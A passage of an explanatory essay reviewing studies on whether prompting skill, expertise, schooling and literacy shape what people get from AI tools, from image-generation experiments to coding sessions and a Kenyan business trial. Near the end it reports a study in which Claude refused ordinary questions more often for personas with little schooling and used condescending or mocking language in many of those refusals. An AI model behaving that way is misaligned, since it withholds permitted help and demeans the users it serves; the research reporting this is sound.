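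In the copying task, a program scored how closely each image resembled the target. Using the old prompts on the new model produced about 51 percent of the total gain, and adapting the prompts produced roughly the other half. In the logo task, the old prompts produced about 93 percent of the gain, and adapting them added about 7 percent, which could be due to chance. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2 in either task, so extra detail seems to help only when a model can act on it.

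Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. A copy has one right answer, so every detail missing from the prompt is a chance to get it wrong, whereas a capable model will find one of the many good brewery logos from a short description. For tasks without a ceiling on quality, they give a second formula, in which adaptation's share of a small improvement is k/(θ + s). This share is close to zero when effort is not burdensome.

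The two percentages differ more than the effects behind them. DALL-E 3 improved copying by only 0.19 standard deviations, but logos by 0.57. Multiplying these gains by adaptation's share gives an adaptation effect of about 0.09 standard deviations in copying and 0.04 in logos. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers averaged ten images per prompt for copying and used single images for logos. But much of the difference between the percentages arises because the new model was so much better at logos on its own.

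The logo scores also don't measure whether people got the logo they had in mind. Another AI model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of images and picked the one that better met the client's brief. The researchers also tried human judges, who agreed no better than chance on some briefs. A designer who had pictured a particular tree, leaning left over the hops, was in effect doing the copying task with a target only she could see. The 7 percent therefore applies only to people who would accept any good logo.

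The experiment measured how much people's prompts changed, on average, when they had a better model. It did not compare skilled with unskilled people using the same model, so "half" is not the share of a result that depends on skill. Its findings on inequality agree with the formula, since the upgrade helped most at the bottom. By the researchers' straight-line estimate, copies at the very bottom of the ranking gained about twice as much similarity to the target as those at the very top. But the ranking is of images, and a skilled person can produce a poor image on a bad attempt. The researchers found no clear sign that adaptation itself widened or narrowed the gap.

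In Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes*, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says people need to keep updating how they use these models to get the most from them. If he is right, users have to relearn how to ask with each new model. Participants learned quickly, in a single session and without training, but they had the target on the screen beside every attempt and could see at once what a prompt had missed. Even people who never adapted would have received half of the gain in copying and nearly all of it in logos.

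### When the system rewrites the prompt

If adding detail helps, software could do it. DALL-E 3 normally has GPT-4 expand each prompt before the image generator receives it. The researchers left this feature on for one group without telling participants, and used a hidden instruction to suppress most of the expansion for the main DALL-E 3 group.

When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts in the copying task, DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58 percent. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture, so the details it added were often wrong. In the logo task, rewriting raised scores by 3.2 percent, but the margin of error ranged from a 5.6 percent loss to a 12.1 percent gain, so rewriting may have had no effect.

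GPT-4 could add words to a prompt but not information about what the person wanted. People copying a picture also couldn't find out why the result contained things they hadn't asked for, so they couldn't correct it. The researchers tested only one rewriting system, which tended to embellish. A system that asked the user a question before adding a detail might do better.

### Failures that nobody notices

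Most people who use a chatbot have no target picture to compare with the answer. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how they fare, using about 27,000 English conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The conversations come from WildChat, a collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. Language models labelled each one for the user's fluency with AI (minimal, low, moderate or high), the complexity of the task on a five-point scale, and any sign of failure. The main results use the 20,969 conversations left after Potts and Sudhof excluded two unusual clusters, one built around a viral prompt and the other apparently from an automated agent in a game's chat group.

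The labelling models detected at least one sign of failure in 64 percent of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24 percent of the least fluent users'. But the least fluent users' failures were more often invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the user did not get what they needed. This was true of 85.6 percent of their failures, compared with 22.1 percent of the most fluent users' failures.

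Potts and Sudhof describe several ways this happens. The system may confidently state something false and the user may believe it, as Owen would if his letter demanded a repair within 24 hours. It may competently answer a slightly different question from the one the user meant. Or the user may leave, which was the pattern most associated with minimal fluency. Fluent users treat the first answer as a draft. The models labelled 93 percent of fluent users' conversations as collaborative, meaning that the user refined the goal and questioned the output along the way, compared with under 1 percent of conversations with users of minimal fluency. A user who objects to a mistake leaves a record of it in the transcript.

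Multiplying the percentages shows a smaller difference. About 21 percent of the least fluent users' conversations contained a wholly invisible failure, compared with about 14 percent of the most fluent users', so the rate was about one and a half times as high, not four times. The gap was larger for plainly visible failures, which occurred in about 3 percent of the least fluent users' conversations and 38 percent of the most fluent users'.

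Part of this result is true by definition. The models labelled people as highly fluent partly for going back and forth with the system, and passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency. Objecting also makes a failure visible, so people labelled fluent for objecting were bound to have more visible failures.

The labels also apply to conversations rather than people, so an experienced programmer who asks how many grams are in an ounce, reads the answer and closes the window would probably look like a novice. The labels therefore mix up skill with task difficulty. Mean complexity was 3.1 for the most fluent group and 1.5 for the least fluent, and that difference alone could explain why the fluent group failed more. Harder tasks could also make their conversations look more skilled, because they give people more to refine and dispute.

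Potts and Sudhof used a statistical model to compare conversations of similar complexity and length, and found that higher fluency went with more success. This is useful evidence, but the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated both fluency and complexity from the same transcripts, so errors in the two ratings may be correlated. Holding length constant is also questionable, because conversations often become long when something has gone wrong.

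Invisible failures are hard for any outsider, human or machine, to judge, because a user who closes the window after one answer may have given up or may have found what they needed. Even if the rates are fairly inaccurate, a developer who counts complaints will hear mostly from users who know how to complain. It's less clear that teaching novices to push back would improve their results, because Potts and Sudhof observed conversations without changing how anyone behaved.

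### A trial with students

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, came closer to testing this with a randomised trial of 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering. The students had to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, friends and anything else except language models. Each student received $50, and the top tenth in the final exam received another $150.

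The ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on average, against 0.48 for the others. This difference is less certain because the analysis covers only those who took the final exam, and 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the other. If the weakest students in the comparison group gave up, ChatGPT helped more than the difference in scores indicates. If the busiest and most able left, it helped less.

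"AI interaction competence" predicted which students gained most from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan define it as the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the output, and keep refining. Neither students' grades nor their scores on an earlier exam clearly predicted who would gain most. Beginners gained more than advanced students if they had this competence, but much less if they lacked it.

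It is unclear how the researchers measured prompting skill, which weakens this as evidence of the skill's value. In describing the survey, they list interaction competence among the things students assessed for themselves, but in the results section they write that they inferred it from behaviour and did not ask students to assess it. This matters because, as van Dijk found for digital skills in general, people's ratings of themselves can differ from their performance. The exam's subject is another problem, because students who already used chatbots well may have found it easier to learn how chatbots work, whatever they used to study. Competence also can't be assigned at random, so its apparent effect may come from something else, such as curiosity.

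The trial also tested ways to help beginners who used ChatGPT. Some received a map of the essential topics and a suggested order for studying them. They averaged 0.45 in the final exam, against 0.38 for beginners without the map, and their scores were less spread out (a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.22). The map seemed to help students with low interaction competence most. However, these groups were small, and neither the higher average nor the greater benefit to less competent students reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and averaged 0.37, so the extra hour apparently did not help.

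If the map's effect is real, unskilled users may be missing knowledge of which questions they could ask. The map showed students which questions existed but gave no advice on wording. Subramonyam and colleagues place this part of the effort before any typing. The map also took little effort to provide, since the researchers could write it once and give it to everyone. Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but none of their groups received any, so the trial can't show whether it works.

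### Does wording still matter?

People often take prompting skill to mean a knack for phrasing, which was once a fair description. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research on how much rewording a request changes the results. It reports that one version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored just over 9 percent with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. The review treats this sensitivity as a continuing problem, though figures like these come from older models.

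Newer and larger models seem to be much less sensitive to how a request is worded. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models within a family get larger, and that almost all models trained for chat or to follow instructions are less sensitive than the raw versions they come from. Users of smaller models therefore still have to word their requests more carefully.

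Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models that reason before answering on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another told the model it was an expert instructor and gave it a careful method to follow, and a third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 got 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent right, respectively, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. Both models date from 2025, and there is no obvious reason to expect their successors to be more sensitive to the prompt's wording on questions like these.

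Popular tricks have fared no better. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises tests in which threatening a model or offering it a tip made no significant difference overall, and asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains while taking 20 to 80 percent longer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that telling a model to act as an expert, which AI companies themselves have advised, brought no consistent gain in accuracy across six models and sometimes made answers worse.

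The Wharton researchers found that changing the prompt could make a dramatic difference on a single question, but they couldn't predict which prompt would help with which question. Nobody can learn to exploit this sensitivity, so it affects experts and novices alike. People who haven't studied lists of recommended phrases are probably at little disadvantage.

Unlike most requests from ordinary users, however, an exam question contains everything needed to answer it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models a task with more room for judgment, asking them to rank the 20 most promising genes from a list of borderline cases. Two prompts with similar meanings produced almost the same selection from some models and almost entirely different selections from others. Each prompt gave steady results when repeated, so a user who tried only one would have had no sign that the wording had influenced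 the selection.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of how these models have changed, argues that getting good results is still difficult, but for different reasons. Users no longer need carefully crafted examples, but results still depend on whether they have specified the task, the format and the available tools. Owen could therefore improve his request, "letter to landlord boiler broken", a good deal by adding the date the boiler stopped, but he would probably gain little by rearranging the words or telling the chatbot that it is a world-class housing lawyer.

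Even professionals leave constraints and context out of their prompts. *Prompt Coach* (2026) scored software developers' prompts on eight qualities, and they averaged about 80 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints and 57 for giving context. Years of programming experience had almost no relation to the scores (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match), which suggests that prompting is a separate skill. However, a language model did the scoring, so the scores measure how well the prompts matched a list of good practices, not whether the resulting programs worked.

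Users seem to be spelling out less of what they want than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that people had chosen to share. The proportion of prompts that named the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points. More people wrote the equivalent of "here's the song" and left the system to infer that they wanted a translation. The 2025 prompts also contained fewer polite phrases, so the politeness that hindered Yang's participants may be becoming less common. The 2025 sample has slightly more messages from the middle of conversations, where the context often makes the action obvious, but this doesn't explain the whole change.

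Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much the system can infer. Users can sensibly omit the word "translate", but omitting a fact is risky because a model that guesses well will still produce a fluent answer without it. The study looked only at prompts, so it can't show how often users left out too much.

Getting the missing facts into a prompt may not take much skill. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared ways of structuring requests and found that prompts improved with a checklist scored highest and needed only one turn on average. Using a checklist doesn't require a gift for phrasing, and one person can write it for thousands of others. For a repair letter, it might list when the fault began, when the landlord first heard about it, and what the tenant wants done. Owen would then know what to include, though he would still have to look up the dates.

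## Do people with less education or expertise gain less?

*It was never the keyboard* (Lokshin, 2026) argues that knowledge of the subject, rather than skill with computers, decides who gets the most from AI. The quality of a checklist for repair letters, for example, depends on how much its author knows about repairs. Lokshin, a World Bank economist, was replying to policy reports that treat weak digital skills as the main obstacle for poorer countries. He thinks models increasingly infer what people mean and ask when they are unsure, which makes knowing the subject more valuable and knowing how to word a request less so.

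Lokshin compares AI to a very knowledgeable colleague. Someone who has to write about astropaleontology but knows nothing about it asks this colleague whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter, learns that there aren't, and can't think of another question. A planetary scientist asks how well a space telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer leads to another question.

Lokshin argues that knowledge helps people direct the system and judge what comes back. As he puts it, "LLMs democratize text production. They do not democratize judgment." The tests on exam questions and popular prompting tricks support his claim about wording, at least for requests that already contain all the necessary facts, but his claim about knowledge needs separate evidence.

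Many experiments seem to contradict Lokshin. He accepts that less-skilled workers have gained most from AI in customer service, professional writing and consulting. He replies that AI will probably take over such structured tasks completely, and that the experiments show who benefits today, not which kind of training will be valuable later. But his argument is a forecast, and it doesn't change who is gaining now.

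"Less skilled" can also mean several things. Owen might have a physics degree but know far less about a landlord's repair duties than a caretaker who left school at sixteen. Some studies have compared people by their schooling, others by the knowledge they show in a task or by how well their businesses were doing, so the results don't all measure the same gap.

### Expertise in coding sessions

The most detailed evidence on subject knowledge comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An agent takes a series of actions on a person's behalf, and Claude Code mostly writes, fixes and runs software.

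A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand, rather than their general expertise, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can still count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the month-end case the script gets wrong.

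Anthropic also used the model to assess whether users achieved their goals. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as software passing its tests or the user confirming the result was right. Novice sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, by people in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery.

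Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of other users'. According to Anthropic, the tasks in experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as those in novices', so easier problems probably don't explain why experts recovered more often.

A typical expert prompt also led Claude to take more actions, about twelve compared with about five for a typical novice prompt. The gap appeared in every kind of work, but it was smaller once Anthropic adjusted jointly for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model family. Each step up the expertise scale then added 9 percent more actions, which compounds to about 41 percent from novice to expert. Experts therefore seem to get more actions from the same effort spent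 specifying what they want, though the additional actions don't necessarily make the work better.

The results by occupation support Lokshin's view of technical skill. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. However, these people had chosen to use a coding tool, and the largest groups outside software included management, finance and science, where many workers have degrees. The study shows that professionals can do without a programming background, but it provides very little evidence about people with little schooling.

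A more serious problem is that the expertise rating partly measures something close to prompting skill, because one of its three signals was how precisely users framed their directions. An accountant who knows every rule but types "reconcile these" would probably get a low rating. Precision depends partly on knowledge, because nobody can spell out a rule they don't know. But we can't tell from the rating whether a session went well because the user knew the rules or because she made the effort to write them down. Lokshin's argument depends on that distinction, and so does the choice of remedy, since a reminder to include the rules would help only someone who already knew them.

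The other two signals raise similar doubts. One was what users asked Claude to verify. Someone who asks it to run tests looks more expert, and is also more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as verified success. Part of the gap may therefore come from experts leaving more evidence of success. That can't explain the whole gap, because 23 percent of novice sessions failed to achieve even partial success, which needs no hard evidence, compared with 8 or 9 percent of other sessions. The last signal was who tended to correct whom, and a session in which Claude often corrects the user may already be going badly.

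Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers. Their experience of delegating may help them direct an agent, or they may be more willing to confirm that they got what they asked for. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the model may have misidentified some people as managers, in which case success may be associated with delegating and specifying tasks the way a manager does. If so, Lokshin is too quick to dismiss the skill of giving instructions.

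The study also can't show who gained most, because it has no comparison with people working without AI. A novice who could never have written the program alone gains a great deal from a 15 percent chance of success with AI, while an expert with a 33 percent chance might have finished the job anyway.

### Same questions, different choices

Lokshin's main example of AI widening a gap is such a trial. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Their businesses included poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. About half the owners, chosen at random, were given an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp with any business question, as often as they liked. The others received a written business guide, which hardly any mentioned using. Owners in both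 groups reported their revenue and profits over the following two months.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been in the lower half for performance before the trial, access to it reduced performance by nearly 10 percent, according to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Those in the upper half may have gained over 15 percent, but this is less certain than the loss because the margin of error includes zero. The difference between the two halves was statistically significant.

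Lokshin explains the result by saying that the struggling owners "didn't know enough to ask anything specific". In an early draft, Otis and colleagues gave a related explanation, that these owners had asked for help with harder tasks. They dropped this explanation from the revised paper, where they report that both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. Questions averaged 13.5 words in the lower group and 14.4 in the upper. They also trained a program to identify which group an owner belonged to from the owner's messages, and it was right 49.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The two groups received much the same advice.

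The two groups used the advice differently. Over the trial, the average owner received about two dozen suggestions. In the lower group, owners with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report advertising or offering discounts, which can cost more than they bring in. Owners in the upper group more often described changes suited to their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found other sources of power to use during blackouts.

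This supports Lokshin's claim that knowledge helps people judge answers, but not his claim that it helps them ask. The struggling owners apparently went wrong in choosing among suggestions, which belongs to the checking part of specification effort. Money may also have mattered, because an owner with little cash can cut prices right away but can't rent out gaming accessories without first buying some.

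Otis and colleagues also made asking easier for everyone. According to their online appendix, they told owners to describe their situation in detail and ask follow-up questions. Their example was a question from a sugarcane farmer who gave the plot's size and location, mentioned a drought, and asked how to earn more without spending more. In hidden instructions, they also told the system that its users were Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. This help may have removed a difference in how owners asked.

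Even so, the farmer's question is 31 words long, more than twice the average length of the owners' questions. Neither group seems to have specified much. When a question leaves out most of the facts about a business, the adviser can only offer a range of ideas, and the owner has to work out which ones fit. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers propose giving the system a user's business data so that it can filter out generic advice. The system would then do some of the judging for the owner, but the trial didn't test this.

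The Kenyan results aren't evidence about schooling, because ninety percent of the owners had at least started college and the researchers grouped them by revenue and profit rather than by education. The AI adviser also ran on a model from 2023, and a newer one might ask more questions before suggesting a discount.

### Schooling and an office task

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared people by schooling in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* and found that AI narrowed the productivity gap. In late 2025 they gave an office task to 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one. The more educated group had completed more than half.

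Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read an attached report, answer three questions about the cause, and propose a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Another AI model scored the replies, mostly on content and partly on writing. Two students marked a sample by hand and gave very similar scores.

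Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups did much better, but the less educated group gained more (1.242 standard deviations, against 0.834). This closed three quarters of the gap, leaving a difference of 0.139 that could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI scored well above more educated people without it.

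The scoring scale may slightly exaggerate how much the gap narrowed. With AI, about 21 percent of the more educated group and 13 percent of the less educated group reached the top of the scale, where any further advantage would not show up. But most participants scored lower, so this can't explain much of the narrowing.

The more and less educated groups took almost the same time without AI, but with it the more educated group finished about 50 seconds sooner on average. Scores alone would not show this difference, though it too could be due to chance.

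Cruces and colleagues also found that both groups sent the assistant about three messages on average, and about two thirds of each group just asked it to write the reply. The more educated gave somewhat more precise instructions about how to reason and what to include. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to copy the assistant's text directly into their answer. These habits may help explain the remaining gap, but they were not randomly assigned, so subject knowledge, careful reading and previous experience with AI could also contribute. In Anand and Idan's trial with students, self-directed skill at interacting with AI predicted gains better than grades did.

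Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had learned something despite copying. They still scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it, even though the assistant had made the two groups' work more equal.

The results don't cover people who left school early or struggle to write. Everyone in the sample had finished secondary school and could do the task on a personal computer. About a third of those who started the experiment didn't complete it.

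### When the task comes in writing

One explanation for the conflicting results is that experiments often give people a written task, so the researchers have already done much of the specifying. The Argentine experiment is a clear example. The boss's email named the problem and asked three definite questions, and the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, so participants had to relay the questions at most.

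| | Argentine office task | Kenyan businesses | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem | The researchers, in the boss's email | The business owner | Mostly the user |
| What the system had to start with | The report that contained the answer | General background on small Kenyan businesses | Often files from the user's project |
| What the user had to judge | Whether a reply answered the boss's questions | Which suggestions suited the business | Whether the software did what was wanted |
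| How researchers grouped people | By schooling | By earlier revenue and profit | By knowledge shown in the session |
| Result for the weaker group | Gained more | Lost nearly 10 percent | Succeeded less often, with no comparison without AI |

The Kenyan trial fits this explanation less well. Owners did have to define their own problems, but if that had widened the gap, the struggling owners should have asked worse questions, and as far as the researchers could tell they did not. Another difference is that a written task specifies what a good answer has to contain. Anyone can check whether a draft answers three questions from the boss, but a Kenyan shopkeeper had no similar way to check whether a discount would pay for itself. Otis and colleagues similarly argue that on a narrow task, AI's suggestions tend to be all useful or all harmful, so it matters little who is choosing among them.

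Other studies give the explanation mixed support. Cruces and colleagues review several from real workplaces. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant helped novices resolve about 30 percent more issues per hour and hardly helped the most experienced. This result fits the explanation because customers usually state their problem, even though no researcher wrote the agents' tasks. The result from a university debating competition fits badly, because AI helped the more able debaters more, even though someone else normally sets the topic.

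Programmers are the hardest case to explain by whether the work comes in writing. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that an AI coding assistant helped the less experienced more, but research on more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mainly to the experienced. Both concern people writing software, so whether the work comes in writing can't explain the difference unless the developers in the experiments received their assignments in a very different form from those in the larger study. The tools, the tasks and the measures of output may matter more.

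None of these studies randomly varied how much of the task people received in writing. The Argentine experiment could easily be adapted to do this by giving some participants the boss's email as it stands and others the same report with a message saying only that business is bad. If the gap between education groups stayed small with the full email and grew with the vague message, the explanation would have much stronger support.

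The existing results suggest that AI would help someone like Owen more with the prose of his repair letter than with deciding whether to include a 24-hour deadline. It can probably bring his prose close to Helen's, because a repair letter is a familiar, well-defined task. A housing adviser who gave him the facts and a short list of what to check would be doing roughly what the researchers did for participants in Argentina.

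### Plain prompts and plain replies

One statistic seems to show that less educated people get less from AI whatever the task. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used Claude to estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the prompts and the replies in a million conversations from November 2025. They then averaged these estimates by country and by American state. Places with higher averages for prompts also had higher averages for replies, with a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 states. They take this to suggest that how people prompt AI "determines how effective it can be".

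The correlation doesn't show that people with less education or expertise gain less. It compares how hard two texts are to read and doesn't measure how good the reply is. A reply that someone with nine years of schooling can read may be complete and correct, and a person who writes plainly may well prefer it to one that takes sixteen years of schooling to read.

It is also a correlation between averages for whole countries and states, so differences in the mix of topics could produce it. In the same data, prompts about managing everyday life needed 9.1 years of schooling and the replies 9.4, while prompts and replies about software both needed 13.8. If 80 percent of conversations in one country concerned everyday life and the rest software, its averages would be 10.0 years for prompts and 10.3 for replies. In a country with the proportions reversed, both averages would be 12.9. Both averages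 would be higher in the second country even if nobody in either country got a simpler answer because they worded a question more simply.

Estimated success rates were, if anything, higher for prompts that needed less education. Tasks whose prompts needed less than a secondary education succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those at college level. Everyday-life requests succeeded 78 percent of the time, and software requests 61 percent. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because educated populations bring harder problems. American states with more sophisticated prompts had higher success rates, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once Appel and colleagues controlled for other differences.

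These figures don't prove that plain writers are well served either. Easy tasks may succeed more often because they are easy, which would hide any penalty for plain wording. Claude also judged success from the transcript, so a user who accepted a wrong answer without complaint could count as satisfied. Potts and Sudhof found this kind of invisible failure more often among the least fluent users.

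The same data give a better reason to expect educated people to gain more, which is that AI seems to speed up complex tasks more than simple ones. Claude estimated that AI made tasks at secondary-school level about nine times faster and tasks at college level about twelve times faster. The advantage remained after Appel and colleagues allowed for the lower success rate of complex tasks. People whose jobs involve such tasks may therefore save more time even if their requests are no better than anyone else's. The estimates are rough, and the school levels describe the difficulty of the text rather than the education of the person who typed it.

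To test whether plain wording itself leads to worse answers, researchers have to change only how the person words the question and check whether the answer is still right.

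## Do people who write with difficulty get worse answers?

About a quarter of adults in rich countries can read only short, simple texts. A page-long chatbot reply would be hard for them to read, and a detailed prompt would probably be even harder to write. *Adult literacy skills*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 26 percent of people aged 16 to 65 scored at Level 1 or below in literacy in its 2022–2023 Survey of Adult Skills. The share ranged from 10 percent in Japan to 53 percent in Chile. People at Level 1 can find information in a short text if the text clearly points to it. People below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences.

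The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* also counts people with weak numeracy, which raises the average to 31 percent (24 percent in England). These adults typically struggle to follow simple instructions or fill in a basic form. Most can understand basic sentences, but the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that they read slowly and make more mistakes. Survey participants at Level 1 took about six seconds to judge whether a sentence made sense, while the best readers took about four. Among adults with low skills, the median was 5.4 seconds for native speakers and 7.5 seconds for others. People who read this slowly need more time to check each draft.

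Weak literacy in the survey's language doesn't always mean little schooling. Of the people who knew too little of the language to take the full survey, 31 percent had a qualification beyond secondary school.

### The articulation barrier

In *The Articulation Barrier* (2023), the usability expert Jakob Nielsen argued that chatbots are hard to use for anyone who can't put their needs into prose. He estimated that this group makes up half the population of countries such as the United States and Germany. His best guess was that only 10 percent of people could write well enough to make advanced use of prompts.

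Nielsen found no large international studies of writing, so he used OECD reading scores from 2012 to 2017 and reasoned that writing is harder than reading. His "half" includes everyone up to Level 2. The OECD now groups Level 2 with Level 3 as medium skills and says adults in this range can understand moderately complex texts. Nielsen also pointed to "prompt engineers", specialists in writing prompts, but this evidence has weakened as models have become less sensitive to wording. He repeats the argument in *Intent by Discovery*, again using literacy research.

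One of Nielsen's own examples suggests that literacy is only part of the problem. In it, a department head gives IT a written specification and gets back software that doesn't do what the department needs. The department head presumably writes well, but still can't anticipate everything the software must do.

People who write with difficulty could get worse answers for three reasons. The model may respond differently to misspellings, dialect or signs of a second language, even when the request includes every fact it needs. The writer may leave out facts the model needs. The writer may also be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. Developers can train a model to ignore misspellings, but that won't supply missing facts or help the writer judge the answer.

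### The same question from a different person

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether three models answered the same questions differently depending on who seemed to be asking. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B, all current in 2024. Each model received 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question. In one biography, Jimmy from small-town Texas says he "didn't get much schoolin'". In another, Alexei from a Russian village describes his fishing and his old car in broken English. Others introduce scientists with doctorates.

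On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. Results on the science questions were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in a follow-up test that used pairs of similarly worded biographies differing only in schooling.

| Science questions | No biography | American, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, more schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
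|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed. With another set of biographies, though, GPT-4's accuracy fell by two to three points for people with little schooling. Llama did much worse with any biography, even the well-educated American's, so the extra text probably distracted it.

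Refusals account for some of Claude's errors. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9 percent of the time for foreign users with little schooling and 3.6 percent of the time when there was no biography. It correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when it had no biography, but told the Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of those Claude gave to less educated users.

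In some of these replies, Claude seems to have treated the biography as a role to play. Asked how to beat inflation, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Someone who asked the question without a biography would be unlikely to get this answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. They are more concerned about memory features, which let a chatbot carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models.

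The questions themselves were in standard English, so the experiment doesn't test how models respond to a badly written question. It also provides little evidence about dialect, because Jimmy's way of speaking comes with a statement that he had little schooling.

### Typing errors and second-language English

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) created different versions of 61 computer-generated cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They added typing errors or extra spaces, put everything in lower case, or made the language more dramatic or less certain, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They then asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med for advice. The smaller Llama model also read all the replies and recorded whether each one recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician,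 or having further tests or other resources.

Models sometimes change their advice even when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that variation. Typing errors changed the advice about managing at home in an additional 7 percent of cases. Most of these changes weren't clearly harmful, but the share of cases in which a model switched to advising home care when clinicians thought the patient needed more rose by 1.8 percentage points. Typing errors caused no statistically significant rise in such mistakes about seeing a clinician or having further tests. Writing in lower case raised mistaken advice to manage at home by 4.6 percentage points, and dramatic language raised it by 5.9.

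In a separate test with 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, typing errors reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points, and so did every other change, including capital letters and swapping the patient's gender when it was medically irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models were brittle in general, and don't claim that any particular change reliably makes answers worse. Brittleness can still be unfair, because it affects people who write in a standard way less often.

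Doctors may react to a patient's style too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did in response to gender and style when the clinical content stayed the same. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, so dialect needs its own tests. A program generated the typing errors in their study, and these may not resemble the mistakes of someone who is learning English or who rarely writes.

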